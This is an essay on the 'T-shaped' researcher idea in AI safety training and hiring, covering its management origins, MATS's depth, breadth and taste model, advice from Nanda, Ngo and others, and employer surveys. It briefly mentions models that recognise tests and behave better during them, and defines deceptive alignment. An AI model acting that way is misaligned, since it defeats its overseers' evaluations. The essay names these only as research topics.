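# The T-shaped researcher: breadth and depth in AI safety training and hiring

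## What a T-shaped researcher is and where the idea came from

A T-shaped researcher is someone with deep skill in one specialty and working familiarity with the rest of the field. The T's vertical stem stands for the specialty, and its horizontal bar stands for the wider knowledge. The phrase comes from writing about managers and engineers, where it has been used since at least 1978. AI safety is the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its training programmes and career advisers use the same idea, often without the name, to tell newcomers what to learn and to describe good candidates. Whether that advice is sound depends partly on what the bar should include, and writers have described it in quite different ways.

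### The stem and the bar

An interpretability researcher, for example, studies what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. This person's stem, or depth, is enough knowledge and technical skill to produce results that other interpretability researchers did not already have. That takes more than having read the literature. It includes knowing the main methods for identifying the internal features a model relies on, writing the code that applies them to a real model, and telling a genuine finding from an artefact of the method.

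The same researcher can also explain what people in other parts of the field are trying to do. Evaluations teams test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, such as whether it could help someone break into a computer network. Governance researchers work on the laws, standards and company commitments that set out what should happen when a model does badly on such a test. Each of these is a research agenda, a line of work with its own problem, assumptions and methods. Breadth is outline knowledge of many agendas and of the organisations that pursue them. The interpretability researcher could not draft a bill, but they might know that evaluators worry about models that recognise a test and behave better during it, and realise that a tool for reading a model's internal states could help to catch this.

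Without the bar, the researcher is a pure specialist, or "I-shaped" in management jargon. Such a person may do excellent interpretability work and still have little idea whether anyone outside interpretability could use it. A researcher who has the bar but lacks the stem can summarise every agenda but can't advance any of them. In AI safety hiring, "generalist" usually refers to someone who works in operations, management or fieldbuilding (recruiting, training and connecting people in the field), rather than to a researcher with broad knowledge.

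Software developers use the term in nearly the same sense. *Expert Generalists*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes T-shaped people as having deep knowledge of one topic and broad but shallow knowledge of many others, and traces the idea to dissatisfaction with having to choose between specialists and generalists. The article gives the example of an experienced Python programmer who joins a team working in Java. The programmer will ask a lot of questions at first but soon become productive, because the core patterns of software development carry over. If research works the same way, some of what looks like breadth is a grasp of principles that several specialties share, and a newcomer could learn some of them while specializing in one.

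### From the "T-shaped man" to IDEO

The earliest known article on the subject is D. L. Johnston's two-page "Scientists Become Managers: The 'T'-Shaped Man", published in *IEEE Engineering Management Review* in 1978. Wilkinson's *New research*, a blog post for the Oxford Review, calls the author "Denis Johnson" in the text but "Johnston, D. L." in the references. Other scholars cite the name as Johnston. In Wilkinson's summary, the article argued that managers had to be both specialists and generalists, with in-depth knowledge of their industry or craft and a wide acquaintance with such things as business and human resources. The typical case is an engineer who becomes a manager and needs to add breadth, the bar of the T, to the depth they already have, which is the stem.

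During the 1980s the consulting firm McKinsey & Company used "T-shaped man" internally when recruiting and developing consultants and partners, both men and women. David Guest brought the phrase to newspaper readers in "The hunt is on for the Renaissance Man of computing," published in *The Independent* on 17 September 1991. Some later accounts misdate the article to 1995, but the reference list of Demirkan and Spohrer's *Cultivating T-Shaped Professionals in the Era of Digital Transformation* (2018) gives the correct date. *T-Shaped Professionals* (Freund, Spohrer and colleagues, 2024) dates the first publication to mention T-professionals to 1991, overlooking Johnston, who used the term thirteen years earlier.

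Employers already wanted people with mixed skills when Guest was writing. *A Primer on the T-professional* (Gardner and Estry, 2017) quotes a 1990 piece about the British Computer Society's search for a "hybrid" manager, who would combine business expertise with computing skills. Guest's T-shaped people had a wider range, and were "equally comfortable with information systems, modern management techniques and the 12-tone scale".

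Two years later Marco Iansiti of Harvard defined the bar of the T much more narrowly. He was studying research and development teams that had to combine new technologies into a product. In the passage that Gardner and Estry reproduce, the model team member is a specialist in ceramic materials who also knows how ceramics interact with other parts of the system, such as the processing of polymers. Breadth here means knowing how your own work affects everyone else's. This is the closest of the business versions to research, and it demands more than general awareness because the ceramics specialist has to know specific facts about the other parts of the system.

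In 1995 Dorothy Leonard-Barton, another writer on innovation, warned that most organisations do not produce T-shaped people on purpose. Their formal incentives reward depth, and they keep calling on experts for what they already know, which makes those experts specialise further. People who develop breadth anyway risk a somewhat marginal career. If the same holds in research, researchers who become T-shaped bear that risk themselves.

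The version that spread among executives came from a *Harvard Business Review* article, *Introducing T-shaped managers* (Hansen and Von Oetinger, 2001). The article addresses the problem of expertise scattered across a large company. Central databases can pass on written knowledge, but they are poor at passing on the unwritten knowledge that people need to find new ways of tackling a problem. Hansen and Von Oetinger proposed making managers responsible both for the results of their own business unit (the stem of the T) and for sharing knowledge freely across the rest of the company (the bar). Their main example was the oil company BP Amoco.

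SHRM's *The Future Manager Is T-Shaped*, a later account by Hansen, describes how this worked in practice. David Nagel, who ran BP's business in Algeria, was responsible for that unit's sales, costs and profits, and also had to help other units and ask them for help. In one year Nagel's team assisted 20 of them. Nagel had to delegate and turn down doubtful requests to keep the unit's own results from suffering. In this version, the bar of the T is a second set of duties that competes with the first for a manager's time. Hansen also calls for some knowledge of other areas (a scientist in product development should know a little about marketing and sales), mainly because collaboration goes badly without it.

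Tim Brown, chief executive of the design firm IDEO, did most to make the term popular. He told Hansen in Chief Executive's *IDEO CEO Tim Brown* that the stem of the T was a skill that contributes to the creative process, whether in industrial design, architecture, social science or mechanical engineering. The bar was a "disposition for collaboration across disciplines", which Brown split into empathy, the ability to see a problem from someone else's position, and an enthusiasm for other people's disciplines strong enough that a person might start practising them. That enthusiasm brings knowledge of other fields, but IDEO looked for the temperament that leads to it.

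IDEO hired with this in mind. Brown said most people leave university I-shaped, with depth but little breadth, so the firm looked for signs that candidates might develop breadth. When candidates described a past project, interviewers noticed whether they talked only about their own work or also about how others had helped them. Because a résumé does not show this, IDEO took on many interns and watched them work before offering jobs. Brown said that in a team of I-shaped people, each discipline argues for its own point of view and the result is a bland compromise. He said people with only breadth also struggle, because IDEO has to design and build things, and colleagues do not respect someone who cannot contribute to that.

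By this stage the bar of the T had meant general culture, knowledge of neighbouring components, a duty to help other departments, and a way of thinking, and its meaning has kept changing. Freund and colleagues built a prototype web tool, MyT-Me, that computes a T-score from a résumé or LinkedIn profile. Education, publications, awards and professional memberships count towards the stem, while experience in areas such as project management, teamwork, communication and empathy counts towards the bar. Our interpretability researcher would probably score more for breadth by having managed a large team than by understanding what governance researchers do. Freund and colleagues also hold that everyone is T-shaped to some extent, including farm and factory workers, which makes the label less useful for telling candidates apart. Other writers have moved on to new shapes. Wilkinson reports growing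 interest in "key-shaped" people, who have several areas of expertise of different depths, like the teeth of a key.

None of this rested on much evidence. Gardner and Estry advocate the T, yet they write that no empirical research compares professionals by how far they combine depth and breadth in the way the model describes. They say the idea grew from anecdote, observation and strong belief. They do discuss a 2016 study by Hamdi, Silong and colleagues, which found that teams using T-model principles did better than others in uncertain conditions and no differently in settled ones. But the study took its measure from an earlier survey whose makers had not described it in terms of the T.

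The management literature offers AI safety a metaphor and some vocabulary, but very little evidence. Even its anecdotes transfer poorly. IDEO's experience is a reason to hire researchers who listen to their colleagues, but it is almost no help in deciding whether an interpretability researcher should spend a month reading about governance.

### The MATS version

The most explicit use of the T in AI safety comes from MATS, a research fellowship that began as the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program and pairs newcomers with senior mentors. In 2023 MATS said its curriculum followed a "T-model of research", in which the two strokes of the T had come to stand for two kinds of search.

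The names "breadth-first search" and "depth-first search" come from computer science. When a program searches a branching structure, breadth-first search examines all the nearby branches before going further down any of them, while depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes before trying the next. For MATS, breadth-first search meant reviewing the literature, building up a "toolbox" of knowledge and noticing gaps. Depth-first search meant forming testable hypotheses, learning the skills a particular project demands and carrying out the research. It also included judging when to descend into a sub-problem and setting checkpoints.

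MATS did not immediately settle on a name for the third element. One description from 2023 calls it epistemology, which in philosophy means the theory of knowledge but here covers a set of working habits. A researcher identifies a threat model, a specific account of how an AI system could cause harm, and reasons backwards from it to something worth doing now. They propose a solution and then try to break it, or generate many ideas and then prune them. They might ask how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power or time, to find out which part of the difficulty would remain. Another description of the T-model has the same first two elements but calls the third originality. That is a different quality, since a researcher can reason carefully without reaching a new conclusion, or reach a new conclusion that is wrong.

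The next version replaced both words with "taste". Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in a retrospective on the MATS program of winter 2023–24, list three dimensions on which the program aims to select and develop its scholars:

- Depth is a thorough understanding of one specialist field of AI safety research, together with enough technical ability, for instance in machine learning, computer science or mathematics, to pursue novel research in it.
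- Breadth is broad familiarity with the AI safety landscape, including its organisations and research agendas. It also takes in a well-stocked toolbox, meaning theorems and other knowledge drawn from many different subfields, and skill at reviewing the literature on a question.
- Taste is good judgement about the direction and strategy of research. It covers which questions and sub-questions to investigate, which hypotheses to consider and which assumptions to test, how to measure progress and present findings, and when to stop or change course. It also covers how to balance risks, such as the risk that safety research makes AI systems more capable.

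The bar of the T in this list is mostly knowledge. The list doesn't include empathy or any duty to help other teams. The toolbox does go beyond knowing who works on what, because a researcher can use a theorem from another subfield in their own.

The list also divides researchers' abilities differently from the 2023 version. The earlier version put forming hypotheses under depth and noticing gaps under breadth, while the newer list puts choosing among hypotheses and deciding which question to investigate under taste. This third element therefore grew partly by absorbing decisions that had been part of depth and breadth, which left those two closer to knowledge and skill alone.

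Comparing research with the business cases shows why those decisions should be treated separately. A designer at IDEO works on a client's problem, and Nagel at BP was responsible for a unit's sales and costs. In both settings somebody else had largely decided what was worth doing, and the T described the kind of person who could do it well. Researchers often have to choose the problem themselves, and in a young field there may be no agreement on which problems matter. Our interpretability researcher could have deep and broad knowledge and still spend a year on a question whose answer would change nobody's plans, or stay with a method for months after the results had stopped improving. More knowledge of either kind might help them notice, but they would still have to decide what to do, and the T doesn't cover that decision.

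The name is still uncommon in AI safety. MATS applied the T label to a model of research in 2023, and its later definitions of depth, breadth and taste express the same idea without using the label.

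## The arguments over learning broadly or deeply first

A T-shaped researcher has both depth and breadth, but a newcomer can't acquire both at once. Some advisers tell newcomers to pick an agenda within weeks and learn about the rest of the field as they go. Others warn that people who specialise this quickly can spend years on questions they never had good reason to think important. Both sides argue mostly from their own experience of research and mentoring.

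### What breadth is for

Breadth is most obviously useful for choosing an agenda. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis*, an essay about that choice, lists eleven questions a newcomer might work on, from how current models behave to which theory of decision-making an advanced AI would follow. It advises newcomers to work out for themselves how AI could cause a catastrophe, then ask which assumptions about the danger each agenda depends on and whether they believe them. Several agendas will probably pass this test, and the essay recommends the narrowest project that would still be enough to solve the problem.

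A project can be too concrete, like a catalogue of one language model's quirks that reveals nothing about the next model, or too abstract, like a general theory of algorithms that can be applied to real systems only after companies have built the dangerous ones. The right balance depends on how you expect dangerous AI to work. If today's language models need only more computing power to become dangerous, a general theory of minds will come too late. But close study of language models may teach researchers little about dangerous AI if it works quite differently.

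The essay treats personal fit as a risky way to choose an agenda, because a gifted researcher on an irrelevant agenda achieves nothing, while someone less suited to a relevant one still achieves something. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, took nearly the opposite view in career advice from 2023. He held that the gap between a great fit and a mediocre one matters more than the other differences between most pairs of jobs in the field.

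The two views differ over how much research agendas vary in value. If most have some value, newcomers should choose by fit, but if many have none, newcomers need to find out which ones those are before they commit. Ngo's own advice gives some support to both views, because he also warns that most research directions fail and tells newcomers to look hard for the core reason to expect a particular one to succeed.

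Breadth is also useful after the choice, for example in carrying methods from one problem to another. In answer to *Build knowledge base first, or backchain?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, one user points out that people who learn a tool only to fix the problem in front of them may understand it through an unusual example, which makes it harder to recognise other places where the tool would work.

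Breadth also helps researchers see where a project fits. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk*, an essay based on conversations with people in AI safety fellowships, compares the field with chemistry. Chemists can do useful work without a theory of why chemistry matters because they broadly agree on what they know and what they don't. AI safety researchers have no such agreement, so those who can't explain why alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) is hard can't tell whether their projects matter.

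Breadth also makes it easier to leave an agenda that has stopped working. Neel Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) describes a series of fads in interpretability. Each was popular for a year or so, made some progress and ran into its limits. One was the study of tiny models trained on simple algorithmic tasks, which Nanda had worked on and no longer recommends. Newcomers catching up on old papers often don't realise that the field has moved on. A researcher who follows several lines of work is more likely to notice and has other work to switch to.

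### The case for starting with depth

The people who advise an early start mostly accept that breadth is useful, but they doubt that a newcomer can get it by surveying the field.

In the comments on the guide, a recent graduate asked Nanda whether to spend hours, days or weeks comparing agendas before learning the basics of one. Nanda replied that many people new to interpretability spend a weekend on a small project when they apply to work with Nanda at MATS, and expected this to teach them much more about whether they want to do interpretability than a lot of reading and thinking would. Nanda made an exception for people who mainly want to think about theories of change, which are accounts of how research would make AI safer.

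That exception covers much of the dispute. A newcomer who spends a weekend studying a model's internals can learn whether they enjoy the work and make progress at it, but not whether interpretability will make AI safer. *The Shortest Path* says people should consider that question before they choose.

Nanda's better argument concerns how people acquire judgement. The guide sorts research skills by how long it takes to find out whether you did well:

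- Within minutes or hours, a researcher knows whether the code for an experiment runs and can start interpreting the result.
- Within days, they find out whether they can explore a problem without getting stuck.
- Over weeks, they learn which experiment to do next and when to drop a project.
- Over months, they learn to come up with good research ideas, which Nanda calls the core of research taste.

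People learn fastest where feedback is quick, so Nanda advises newcomers to practise the skills with quick feedback first and rely on others for the slower ones, for instance by extending a published paper or taking a problem from a mentor. Nanda's guide recommends at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks of throwaway projects of one to five days each, then sprints of one or two weeks that can grow into full projects. Judging whole agendas takes at least as long to learn as judging project ideas. On this argument, a newcomer who starts by surveying the field attempts the hardest task first. Nanda also warns that novices tend to become confident in ideas before they can recognise bad ones.

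Nanda tells people to put breadth before depth in the first month, but he means breadth within interpretability, which they get by skimming its techniques and papers. This widens the stem of the T a little but doesn't extend the bar.

Ngo's advice from 2023 follows the same order. People from physics and mathematics often assume they need long preparation, but Ngo considered deep learning a much shallower subject than theirs. First-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin, the ability to write code matters more, and newcomers can pick up many of the ideas behind alignment as they work. For governance, Ngo similarly advised newcomers to pick one topic, such as how to detect data centres, and write about it. They could plausibly produce something new within six months, then branch out to neighbouring topics. Ngo thought broad strategy research went much better when it grew out of detailed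 expertise, and called starting with broad strategy a bad plan.

The answers on LessWrong show where this advice needs qualifying. One person, writing after about a year of study, recommended learning the obvious mathematical prerequisites (linear algebra, basic probability and algorithms) and then backchaining, which means working backwards from the goal and learning only what each step requires. They thought a long course of textbooks was a poor use of time even for theorists. For example, someone who wants to build a desirable property such as caution into an AI system first has to decide what caution means and whether it is worth having, and a textbook on dynamical systems won't help with either decision.

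The person who gave the answer about untypical examples leaned towards foundations but reached nearly the same conclusion. They recommended learning linear algebra and probability properly, as subjects in their own right, but thought that for the more conceptual work it was probably enough to know roughly what each theory is about and look it up later. Another respondent said the order depends on the goal, and suggested more depth first for someone founding a company on a specific alignment idea and mostly backchaining for someone going into governance. So even those who favoured foundations were defending only a few mathematical subjects, which belong to the stem of the T for most technical researchers, and none of them proposed a long survey of other people's agendas.

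Reading can also become a substitute for research. Nanda describes people who spend months on papers before writing any code, and others so intent on finding the best thing to do that they never do anything. The graduate who had asked about comparing agendas recognised the habit and described following links between articles that each gave a different view of what to work on. TsviBT, who spent about a decade on the theoretical side of alignment, has little else in common with Nanda but agrees on this. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* suggests reading some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment and not much more, because nobody has yet written down the understanding a newcomer needs.

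Another argument for early depth is that it can help a researcher's career. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that people who join a small, fast-growing field can quickly become some of its most experienced members. But Nanda put this down largely to luck and to joining interpretability at the right time. A newcomer can't count on the same luck, and recognising a small field that is about to grow takes some knowledge of other fields.

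### What early specialists may miss

If newcomers can't judge research agendas, someone else has to do it for them, usually a mentor. Ngo wrote in 2023 that a shortage of mentors was holding the field back, and advised people with little research experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority. Critics of early specialisation worry that newcomers then adopt their mentor's assumptions.

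*If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* explains how this can happen even when everyone means well. Its author had talked one-to-one with about 75 fellows from five programmes, and thought a large fraction of researchers in such fellowships couldn't explain from first principles why AI is dangerous. The fellowships last 8 to 12 weeks, barely enough for a project, and mentors usually want help with their own agendas. A finished paper impresses employers more than a better understanding of the problem does, and it is embarrassing to tell colleagues at an AI safety fellowship that you don't see why AI is a threat. "A large fraction" is an impression from informal conversations, mostly with governance fellows, and the essay gives no count, but the incentives it describes are plausible.

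The best reply to the essay's complaint, which the essay also gives, is that understanding may come from doing a lot of research with good mentors, running experiments and hitting dead ends. The author thinks this is partly true, and that a fellowship that presses people for output is probably better than one that produces 30 confused people and no papers. The author asks for more balance within fellowships but doesn't suggest delaying research until people are no longer confused.

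TsviBT is less willing to wait for understanding to arrive. *Abstract advice* warns that people often go years without questioning assumptions that would change what they work on, and by then they have built a research life around them. The advice is for people working on what TsviBT considers the core of the problem, and TsviBT says it comes without evidence. But it identifies a risk that Nanda's schedule leaves out. Researchers lose only five days to a bad five-day project, but they can hold a bad assumption about which agenda matters through any number of successful projects, because none of them tests it.

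Relying on an expert's ranking doesn't guarantee protection, because experts change their minds. In 2023 Ngo named three main areas of promising alignment research. Scalable oversight, which uses AI models to help people supervise more powerful ones, came first. Alignment theory came last, and Ngo wasn't optimistic that any of its listed agendas would succeed. In *What just happened?* (2026) Ngo argues that most alignment research no longer aims at scientific progress. Ngo now considers agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed agents are, the only subfield that is reliably good to promote in general. That subfield is close to the alignment theory that came last in 2023. The second essay in the series describes scalable oversight as an intermediate step away from trying to solve the alignment problem.

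A newcomer who specialised in scalable oversight on Ngo's advice would find that Ngo now criticises it. But surveying the field in 2023 might not have helped them much, because they would mostly have found opinions like Ngo's.

Early specialists may also drift towards tractable problems. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* opens with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park and searches under a streetlight because he can see there. TsviBT argues that researchers might do the same because the most important problems are hard to state clearly, and so attract less funding and fewer jobs, mentors and collaborators. Someone who goes where the mentors are will tend to end up working on problems that people already know how to approach.

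One reader of *What just happened?* defended tractable work with the example of the steam engine, which came more than a century before thermodynamics and gave scientists something to measure. Another reader pointed out that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research into heat, so engineers were already using theory. Even with this correction, the example favours practical work, provided someone nearby is thinking about what the results mean.

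Critics of early specialisation suggest exercises that are closer to research than to reading. *If you don't feel deeply confused* recommends writing out an argument for why AI is dangerous, without references, then investigating where you get stuck. It also recommends spending perhaps five hours a week, or 60 hours over a twelve-week fellowship, on one senior researcher's work until you can predict how they would answer a new question. TsviBT recommends inventing proposals for safe AI and finding out why each one fails. Beginners' proposals should mostly be complete, because someone who designs a single component can leave the hard part of the problem to other components. These exercises partly answer Nanda's objection to reading, since newcomers produce something they can find fault with, but they give much weaker feedback than an experiment does.

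### An illustration with 1,000 hours

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows which of these disagreements matter most. A newcomer has 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Each agenda has a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Surveying an agenda takes 50 hours and reveals its exact value. The newcomer surveys *k* agendas, chooses the best and spends the remaining time on it. Their output is the value of the chosen agenda multiplied by the share of the 1,000 hours left after surveying.

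The best of *k* such agendas has an expected value of *k*/(*k* + 1), and the surveys use up 0.05*k* of the time. Expected output is therefore

*k*/(*k* + 1) × (1 − 0.05*k*).

Output is 0.475 with one survey, rises to 0.60 with two, and peaks at 0.64 with four. Those four surveys take 200 hours, so the newcomer does best by spending a fifth of the time on breadth. Further surveys reduce output, and a newcomer who surveys ten agendas produces about 0.45, less than someone who surveys a single agenda.

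Other assumptions give quite different answers.

| Assumption | Whose view it resembles | Best plan | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A survey takes 50 hours and is accurate | Breadth first | Survey 4 agendas (200 hours) | 0.64 |
| A survey takes 10 hours and is accurate | Breadth first, with quick surveys | Survey 9 agendas (90 hours) | 0.82 |
| A survey takes 50 hours, with an even chance that all the newcomer's surveys are worthless | Between the two | Survey 3 agendas (150 hours) | 0.53 |
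| A survey takes 50 hours and reveals nothing | Depth first, because newcomers can't judge | Skip the surveys and start on any agenda | 0.50 |
| A mentor assigns an agenda worth 0.8 | Depth first, under a good mentor | Start at once | 0.80 |

When each survey takes less time, the newcomer should look at more agendas but spend less time on breadth overall. The accuracy of the surveys matters more than how long they take. A newcomer who starts on a random agenda without surveying any has an expected value of 0.5, and surveys with an even chance of being worthless add only 0.03 to that. If Nanda is right that the judgement needed to assess agendas takes months of research to develop, surveying early is nearly a waste of time.

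The mentor's agenda is worth taking if its expected value is above 0.64, the most the newcomer could get from 50-hour surveys. If mentors' agendas are no better than average, starting on one immediately yields 0.5, so the newcomer should survey first. Nanda and TsviBT would probably disagree more about the expected value of a mentor's agenda than about anything else in the model.

The best number of surveys also depends on the time available. With surveys of 50 hours each, it is two in a twelve-week fellowship of about 480 hours and thirteen over 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of work. A fellow who hardly looks beyond the mentor's agenda may be using the fellowship sensibly but still getting too little breadth for a career, especially if nobody sets aside time for it afterwards.

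A newcomer can also do better than the formula by not fixing the number of surveys in advance. Someone who takes the first agenda worth at least 0.7 will survey 3.3 agendas on average and can expect about 0.71. This resembles the advice to start somewhere and move on if it disappoints, but it still requires recognising a good agenda from a survey alone.

The model leaves out several factors that would change the best number of surveys. It counts every hour as equally productive, but research skill compounds, and surveys leave fewer of the later hours when the researcher would be most productive. If output grew with the square of the hours left, the best number of surveys would fall from four to three. A newcomer may also learn methods from one agenda that help with another, which favors more surveys. If half of each survey counted as useful work on the agenda finally chosen, the best number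 would rise from four to five.

The model also leaves out other people's choices. If a hundred newcomers survey the same agendas and correctly identify the same best one, most of them will add little by joining it. A comment on *The Shortest Path* argues that under uncertainty no single direction is best, and that the aim should be to spread people well across all of them. A newcomer with no strong preferences should then choose an agenda that has too few people for its promise, and one with strong preferences should give them some weight because they affect productivity. To follow this advice, a newcomer needs to know how good each agenda is and how many people already work on it. Someone who has seen only a mentor's agenda is unlikely to know this, but a programme that places many newcomers could keep track of it for them.

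## What employers and training programmes report

MATS doesn't put much emphasis on broad knowledge when it selects fellows, mostly because mentors don't necessarily want it. Ryan Kidd, the fellowship's co-executive director, said this in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He thought this might be a weakness if MATS didn't help fellows build breadth once they arrived.

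### How MATS selects fellows

Mentors largely choose the selection criteria. Some rely on CVs and timed coding tests, while Neel Nanda judges applicants by a short interpretability project. Kidd named finished research and a reference from someone important as the most persuasive evidence. Some mentors also ask about ideas from the wider field, though the ideas that matter depend on the project. For example, researchers in AI control try to keep AI systems from doing harm even if those systems are working against their developers. Applicants to a control project should know about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to hide different goals. Applicants to an interpretability project often don't need to. This resembles Iansiti's version of the T, in which the ceramics specialist has to know about neighbouring components but not all of engineering.

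Kidd still advises applicants to get a shallow, broad understanding of the literature. Without it, fellows can start a project and then realise they don't know where the gaps in the field are, how their work fits in or how to choose an original direction. Kidd suggests following new papers closely only in your own specialty. For everything else, a monthly research roundup or a yearly look at BlueDot Impact's latest introductory AI safety course is enough.

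Kidd had sounded less worried in 2025, in the comments on Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd wrote that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years. A critic replied, without having counted, that half the fellows finishing the programme couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd, who hadn't counted either, thought that was wrong, but guessed that the average fellow spent much more time on experiments relative to reading about strategy than three years earlier, and was glad of the change.

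Kidd had cited rising mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores as evidence that MATS fellows were improving. The critic's better point was that all three would rise whether or not fellows understood the field, if more mentors wanted only machine learning skill and MATS got better at finding it. Kidd largely accepted this reading of the mentor ratings, and called it "a feature, not a bug" that more and more mentors cared mainly about fellows' ability to carry out research, usually in machine learning, and not about their knowledge of AI safety strategy.

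That remark is easier to reconcile with Kidd's worry in 2026 if you consider who benefits from breadth and when. A mentor with a ten-week project gains most from someone who can run the experiments. The fellow needs breadth later, when choosing the next project, and by then the mentor may no longer be involved. So mentors can be right about whom they need while the field ends up with too few researchers who have breadth.

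### What fellows said they gained

MATS once emphasized breadth more. It told prospective applicants for the winter 2023–24 program that the ideal candidate would know as much about the field as someone who had completed an introductory alignment course. Rocket and colleagues asked the 63 scholars (now called fellows) in that cohort to rate themselves out of ten at the start and end of the program. Mentors rated them once, about halfway through.

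| Quality | What a self-rating of 10 meant | Average self-rated gain | Mentors' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Able to discuss any major alignment organisation's agenda fluently with its researchers | 1.93 | 6.9 |
| Depth | World-class technical skills for the chosen research direction | 1.53 | 7.4 |
| Taste | Able to lead a research team | 1.35 | 7.2 |

Scholars thought they had gained most in breadth, although they spent most of the programme on their own projects. But a point on one scale isn't equivalent to a point on another. A few good conversations might raise someone's understanding of other organisations' agendas by a point, while a similar rise in taste could take a year of research.

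The larger problem is the lack of a comparison group. When asked what they would most likely have done without MATS, 24% of scholars said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said independent alignment research with one. They would presumably have learned something that way too, so the ratings can't show how much of the gain came from MATS. Self-ratings also depend on how well people can judge what they don't know. Some scholars' scores fell, and Rocket and colleagues suggest that some of them may have discovered they had understood less than they thought. A scholar who learned a great deal could therefore end up with a lower score. The mentors' ratings don't solve this, because they were given only once and so can't measure change.

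It's also unclear where the breadth came from. MATS ran seven weekly strategy discussions on questions such as how hard alignment is and what AI companies are doing. The median scholar attended four. About 51% of scholars wanted fewer, and another 6% wanted many fewer. One scholar said finding half a day for the reading and discussion became a lot harder as deadlines approached. MATS decided to make the discussions opt-in. Kidd reported in 2025 that strategy workshops and reading groups had generally drawn low engagement.

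This is some evidence of what fellows want when their time is short, and it fits the earlier calculation that a short fellowship leaves little room for surveying agendas. It may also reflect poor sessions, since many scholars asked for stronger facilitation and one wanted more technical readings of the kind people don't make the effort to understand on their own.

### What employers ask for

Employers outside research seem content with quite limited breadth. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (September 2025) summarises answers from 38 people running leading organisations that work on making advanced AI go well. Several said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship can give enough AI context to someone who is talented or has one to three years of relevant experience. BlueDot's course on AI strategy takes 30 hours, less than it takes to examine a single agenda in the 1,000-hour model.

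The respondents excluded technical AI research from this advice. They may have meant that researchers need more breadth, or that no short course can provide the technical depth the work requires. The second reading fits better with how MATS mentors choose fellows.

In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared about AI risk. BlueDot likewise saw a lack of context as a barrier, calling it the biggest one for capable people entering the field, and recommended its own course as the remedy. BlueDot has an obvious interest in that conclusion, although the course is free and the 80,000 Hours respondents also recommended BlueDot. According to BlueDot, employers value the course partly as a sign of motivation, apart from the context it provides.

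The most detailed account of research hiring comes from MATS, whose interviewer John Teichman spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they looked for candidates who needed little supervision. They relied heavily on references from researchers they already trusted, because working with someone revealed more about them than an interview or even a publication did.

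Some employers wanted mentors to write standard evaluations of departing fellows. For these, MATS lists research taste, speed of execution, communication and independence, but not breadth. It describes taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Yet the recommendations also include broad exposure to forecasting, the economics of computing power, the plausibility of different threat models and the assumptions behind research agendas. Breadth was thus something training programmes should provide, while employers mainly cared whether the people they hired could work well without much help.

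Google DeepMind's AGI safety team said in a 2026 recruitment post that it wanted no single type of person, but it especially asked for agency, teamwork and "mission alignment", which means accepting that artificial general intelligence might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence. To hold that view sincerely, a candidate needs to understand some of the argument about AI risk, but not what every other safety team is doing. The request for teamwork is closer to Tim Brown's version of the T at IDEO.

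Job adverts provide a check on what employers say in interviews. Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI Safety* (2026) analyses three years of adverts on the 80,000 Hours job board. The board tagged research as a main skill in 43% of them. It tagged research together with policy in 11.3%, and with software engineering in 9.9%. Nearly half of all policy and software engineering posts also called for research.

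Zurek concludes that people who combine skills are in strong demand. But combining two main skills is different from having one specialty and a basic knowledge of everything else, and a job tagged "research" and "policy" may just be a job in policy research. The tags also record only the most important skills, so these figures would not show whether an employer hoped that an interpretability researcher would know a little about governance.

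### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

The T describes one ideal researcher, but a field might do better with several kinds. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews for MATS with researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others. They sorted the people whom organisations needed into three types:

- Connectors link theory with experiments and often start new agendas. They choose experiments using their own theoretical models, tend to know the literature extensively and refine their ideas by debating them with many colleagues.
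- Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results, usually within an agenda that already exists. They can develop good taste this way, but don't always have a connector's conceptual grounding.
- Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but contribute most by managing people and projects and by communicating.

Connectors come closest to having all three qualities MATS named. An iterator can be nearly I-shaped and still be very useful, at least early on. An amplifier's breadth is mostly skill with people, as breadth was at IDEO.

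In 2024, safety teams at the largest AI companies wanted iterators most, followed by amplifiers. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also put iterators first, while those with 10 to 30 prioritised amplifiers because they had grown large enough to need managers. Few wanted connectors, and one interviewee complained of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. A small organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's ideas and doesn't need someone else with a different vision.

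A commenter objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a serious problem for the ranking, because if connectors mostly start new organisations, vacancies at existing ones won't reflect their value. Funders might correct for this, but those interviewed also preferred proposals within a few established directions.

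Another commenter, from Anthropic's interpretability team, said managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire. One of the report's co-authors replied that a manager makes room for perhaps five to ten more iterators, so a team can urgently need one manager and still need more iterators than managers in total. Many interviewees had asked for something like 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers and one or two connectors. Those numbers are headcounts and are weak evidence of how much each person would contribute.

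Kidd's critic from 2025 doubted that the types were real or captured much of what matters. yams and colleagues partly agree. They concede that few people fit one type, experienced researchers are often impossible to classify, and some influential careers fit none of the types. They drew the types from interviews and didn't test whether researchers' measured skills fall into three groups. It is therefore safer to use the types to describe the work a team needs than to classify people.

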